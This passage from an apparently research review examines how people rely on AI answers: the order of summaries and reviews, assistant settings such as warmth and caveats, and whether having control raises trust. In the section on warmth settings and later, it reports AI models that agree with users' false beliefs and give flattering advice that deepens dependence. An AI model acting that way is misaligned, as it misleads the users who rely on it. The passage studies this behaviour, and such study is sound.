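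The published model implies that, for someone with an average earlier rating, a summary shifted attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. When summaries came first, negative ones shifted attitudes by about 1.5 points and positive ones by about 0.3. Reviews, however, had about the same influence in either position. These results only partly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that people anchor on whatever they see first, because if first impressions were all that mattered, reviews should also have had less influence when they came second.

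There was no right answer about how good a dog leash is, so the experiment measured influence rather than calibrated reliance. That influence is useful if the summary is accurate. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people's opinions moved more towards the reviews, which suggests that reading reviews can correct the impression left by a misleading summary. But on a real shopping site, many people may never scroll down to the reviews.

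People also underestimated the summaries. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it shifted their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Helpfulness and influence differ, since a summary can sway people who find it unhelpful. But a user who doesn't notice the influence has little reason to move the summary further down the page.

The skin disease experiments varied when participants saw the AI's advice, which could be right or wrong. Half of the participants answered first without the AI's prediction, then again with it. The others saw the prediction from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the prediction hidden. Final accuracy was nearly the same for both orders, both among lay people (p = 0.650) and among physicians (p = 0.572).

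The abstract nevertheless says that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. The main support for this is the share of participants who were right only when the AI was right. When the AI came first, this share was about 8 percentage points higher on average among lay people, though the difference was not significant for any type of explanation, and 19 points higher among physicians who read the language model's explanations. These results point in the same direction as Yan's trial with trainee teachers, where judging first clearly protected people from misleading advice, but they are much less conclusive.

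If it does help users to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, they need to be able to choose that order before the answer appears. A button that hides the AI summary on a shopping page comes too late for someone who has already read it.

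## Settings in AI assistants, and whether having control raises trust by itself

A standing setting lets users make such a choice before any answer appears. If a shopping site offered one, someone who wants to read the reviews first could turn AI summaries off once instead of hiding each one. But they would have to decide without knowing anything about the summaries they would miss.

### What users can set

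ChatGPT users can set the warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis in its answers to more, less or default, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates these settings to December 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of the new GPT-5.2 model. Once someone changes a setting, ChatGPT tries to follow it in the current chat and all new ones.

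ChatGPT users can ask for shorter answers, fewer caveats or a source for every claim in custom instructions, which apply across chats. In 2024, Anthropic added preset styles such as "concise" and "explanatory" to its assistant Claude. None of these styles is meant to help users check an answer.

Users have less say over how much of a model's reasoning they see. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, some models reason in a hidden message before they answer, and users see at most a summary. OpenAI hides the message partly for competitive reasons and partly because it may contain material that breaks the company's rules. A summary is probably less useful than the full reasoning for finding mistakes, since it can leave out the step that went wrong.

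Search engines differ in whether users can turn AI answers off. In 2025, DuckDuckGo let people choose whether AI answers appeared often, sometimes, only on demand or never. The on-demand option is unusual for a persistent setting because it lets users decide again with each search. Google had no setting for turning off its AI summaries, though its "Web" filter reduced the results page to links.

### Which defaults users may change

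OpenAI's Model Spec sorts its rules by who can change them. Users can't change the strictest rules. They can change "user-level" defaults, but only by asking explicitly. The weakest rules, called guidelines, can also be changed implicitly by context. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. OpenAI makes as many of the rules guidelines as it can, to avoid being paternalistic.

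OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec in October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the levels work much as before. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style rules, so that style adapts to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. Users can ask the model to argue for one side, but it shouldn't do so just because it guesses they would like to hear it.

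This distinction seems sensible. Users will notice unwanted bullet points and can object, but they may never find out that a model is supporting their mistakes because it has inferred that they like to be told they are right.

The new Spec also covers requests that may conflict with what the user would want after more thought. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't act as if they had already changed their mind.

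Similarly, Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while also caring about their long-term wellbeing (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). Users can ask for blunt feedback, for instance. They can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal problems, as long as nothing indicates that they are at risk. Claude shouldn't try to increase people's reliance on it for its own sake, and whether reliance is healthy depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, relying on Claude for a piece of code can be healthy for someone who doesn't want to learn programming.

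That is a different standard from calibrated reliance. A person can be happy, on reflection, to depend on an assistant for code and still accept code that doesn't work.

People may also not know how much they rely on an assistant. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who shared their chat histories. The participants often did not realise how much they treated chatbots as authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, and were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. So users might choose different settings after seeing a summary of their past use. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, and most of these personal questions have no right answer to measure reliance against.

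### Why a setting can't react to a wrong answer

People may click for a second opinion because something about the answer made them suspicious. In the experiments on film reviews and face matching, people asked for checking information only slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but they had the chance to notice the error. Users choose a standing setting before the answer exists, so it can't depend on such suspicion and applies equally to right and wrong answers.

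So a setting can easily change how often people follow the AI overall, but it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones only if it shows them something that differs when the answer is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, so a setting that adds links to sources could help. It isn't obvious how a setting for friendlier answers would.

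Choosing in advance also has advantages. Some of the loan officers in Chan's study seem to have avoided explanations that might have made it uncomfortable to follow the AI. They could not have done this as easily if they had agreed beforehand to see every explanation. A setting also takes no attention once it is in place, whereas the students in the flight simulation had to keep thinking about the space bar.

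The drawback of a setting is that people may forget about it. Operators who could change their level of automation at any time mostly stayed with a favourite level, and chatbot users probably revisit their settings even less often. A preference that made sense for one kind of question then carries over to others it may not suit.

### Turning caveats off

Suppose Nora is tired of warnings about raw eggs in recipes and tells her assistant to stop adding caveats. Months later, she asks whether she can take two medicines together. She has forgotten the instruction, so she may interpret the lack of a caveat as a sign that the answer is certain.

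How much she loses depends on what the caveats were like. Say the assistant answers 100 of her questions and gets 90 right. She accepts 95% of answers without a caveat and 60% of answers with one. When she doesn't accept an answer, she looks the question up elsewhere and gets it right 80% of the time. The table compares caveats on every answer, selective caveats (on six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones) and no caveats:

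| | Follow rate, AI right | Follow rate, AI wrong | Discrimination | Nora's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat on every answer | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 86.0 |
| Selective caveats | 91.5% | 74% | 17.5 points | 90.6 |
| No caveats | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 89.5 |

If every answer came with a caveat, she gets 3.5 more answers right by turning the caveats off, because they only made her doubt an accurate assistant. If the caveats were selective, she gets about one fewer right by turning them off, and her discrimination between the assistant's right and wrong answers falls to zero. In practice, she would probably learn to ignore a caveat that appeared every time, a problem Bo and colleagues warn of with reminders to verify, so removing it would change very little.

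Nora will find it hard to tell whether her assistant's caveats are useful. When they are selective, an answer with a caveat has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with about 5% for an answer without one. But nine of the 15 caveats she sees are still on right answers, and she might naturally remember those false alarms and turn off useful caveats.

Some experimental evidence suggests that expressions of doubt help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggests that they did better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Users might still turn such caveats off, as many of Bo and colleagues' participants would probably have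 done with the reminder to verify.

A more useful setting would separate general warnings from doubts about a particular answer. Nora could then turn off warnings about raw eggs and still be told that the assistant was unsure about her medicines. Similarly, Anthropic's rule lets users turn off suggestions to seek professional help only while there is no sign of risk. But such a setting works only if the assistant can detect when its answers are unreliable.

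### Does having control make people trust an AI more?

People might also trust a system more just because they can adjust it. If so, even a seemingly harmless settings menu could make them follow more wrong answers.

The best-known evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Participants forecast how well students had done on a standardised test and earned more for accurate forecasts. They chose once, for a whole series of forecasts, whether to use their own or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect, so the choice worked much like a standing setting.

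In the first experiment, 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About three-quarters chose it when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, or when they could change only ten of the forecasts. In the second experiment, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, and about 70% when they could. The share was similar whether the limit was ten, five or two percentiles.

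People seem to want some control, but not necessarily much. Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles barely helps when it is off by 40, but having the option made people more willing to use the model. Their forecasts were better as a result, because the model was more accurate than they were.

In a third experiment, people who had been able to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did. They were right, but being able to adjust a forecast is no evidence that the model is better. This option might well have made a poor model more popular too.

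The experiments measured how often people chose the model and how accurate their forecasts were, but not whether people accepted its good forecasts more readily than its bad ones. The participants also controlled the model's output itself. Choosing how an answer looks is a weaker form of control and may affect trust less.

#### Settings that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control* (2018), by Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, covers a case closer to a choice about display. The researchers built a social media feed with control settings, some of which worked and some of which had random effects, and tested it in an interview study and an online study. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves.

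Something similar could happen with AI assistants, where it is also hard to tell whether a setting works. A user who asks for careful answers can't see what the assistant would have written otherwise. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow its Spec. An instruction to "double-check everything" might therefore reassure the user without making the answers more accurate.

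But Vaccaro and colleagues measured satisfaction with a feed, which is very different from believing a false medical claim. Participants did not have to decide whether to act on what the feed showed them. The result supports the worry about unearned trust only if satisfaction with a system also makes people less critical of its answers, which the study did not test.

#### Feeling in control of a decision

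In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) studied whether explanations affect people's sense of control. They showed 557 students business decisions, such as whom to hire, with an AI's recommendation. One group saw only a brief statement, and the other saw six to eight bullet points of reasoning. The students rated how much the decision would feel like their own. The average rating was 3.84 out of 5 with the brief statement and 3.73 with the detailed reasons.

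The difference is small. If you picked one student at random from each group, the student with the brief statement would report the greater sense of control only about 55% of the time. At the end, the two groups also gave nearly identical answers about their autonomy when working with AI.

Margondai and colleagues recommend showing short summaries by default and letting users choose how much detail to see. That may be good advice, but no one in their experiment had that choice. They also didn't measure whether students followed good recommendations more often than bad ones, and a student can feel that a decision is entirely her own even when she has followed a bad recommendation from the AI.

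*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) let people question an AI about its loan decisions. They rated their trust in it at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 2.98 among people who got no explanation. One of the study's two AIs was deliberately bad, so it could have been used to look for unearned trust. But the study had only 15 participants across four kinds of explanation, about four per kind, and its results cover trust ratings rather than how often people followed each AI.

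### When a tone setting changes the answer

Hiding a similarity score leaves the AI's verdict unchanged, but changing a chatbot's tone setting may also change the content of its answer, because the model writes a new answer to suit the setting.

Even OpenAI's own examples of the warmth setting, two answers to a request for job interview tips, differ in content. The less warm version recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warmer one mentions neither. These are short illustrations and not a test, but they show that a friendly phrase can take the place of advice.

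In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer replies and compared them with the original versions. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering factual questions and giving medical advice, and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained to be colder did not become less accurate in the same way, so the training process alone doesn't explain the errors.

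The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those could miss the problem. But these were models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers changed them through extra training. A menu option may work through a simple instruction to the model, which could add far fewer errors. The study gives developers a good reason to test their warmth settings, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes more mistakes when someone selects "more" warmth.

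Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured the models' errors but not how users responded to them. If people followed the warm model just as they had followed the original, they would still be worse off. Suppose Ada follows 90% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones on yes/no questions. If the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, hers falls from 85% to 80%, even though she distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

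She might also trust the warmer model more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report experiments in which 1,604 people got advice from an AI about personal conflicts. Those given flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated the advice as better, trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. If users choose settings by how much they like the replies, some will pick the version worse for them.

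### When more trust is a gain

Some of this extra trust may be useful, because many people rely on AI too little. In Dietvorst and colleagues' study, participants who could adjust the model did better because more of them stopped using their own, worse forecasts. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment and the less trusting doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study also relied on AI too little. A settings menu that made such people more willing to take the AI's advice could improve their decisions even if it had no other effect.

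Suppose that in a yes/no task, having settings raises a person's follow rates for right and wrong AI answers by five percentage points each, without changing their discrimination. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the person gains 4.5 right answers per 100 cases and loses 0.5, for a net gain of four. They gain more right answers than they lose as long as the AI is right more than half the time.

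This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With the same AI, the extra trust does more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a question about mixing medicines, but probably not of one about which film to watch.

Trust that comes from having control also need not fall when the AI gets worse, because it isn't based on the AI's performance. Someone who follows an assistant because of its good record may become more careful after a few mistakes, but someone who follows it because they set it up may blame their settings, as the social media users did. Telling people how accurate the AI is seems a better way to reduce under-reliance, since it gives them a reason to trust a good system and not a bad one.

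Nobody seems to have measured how the real settings of a current AI assistant affect calibrated reliance. The experiment on expressions of doubt comes closest to testing the effect of a caveat setting, but the researchers chose the wording and participants had no settings to change. The experiments that gave people control measured other things, such as satisfaction or how often people chose a model.

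Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant with a working settings menu, one with a dummy menu that does nothing, or one with no menu. Everyone would ask questions with known answers, and the assistant would get some of them wrong. If people with the dummy menu followed more wrong answers than people with no menu, the feeling of control would be the cause. Comparing the working menu with the dummy would show what the settings themselves add. Researchers would also have to check the assistant's accuracy under each setting, since a change in tone could change which answers are wrong.
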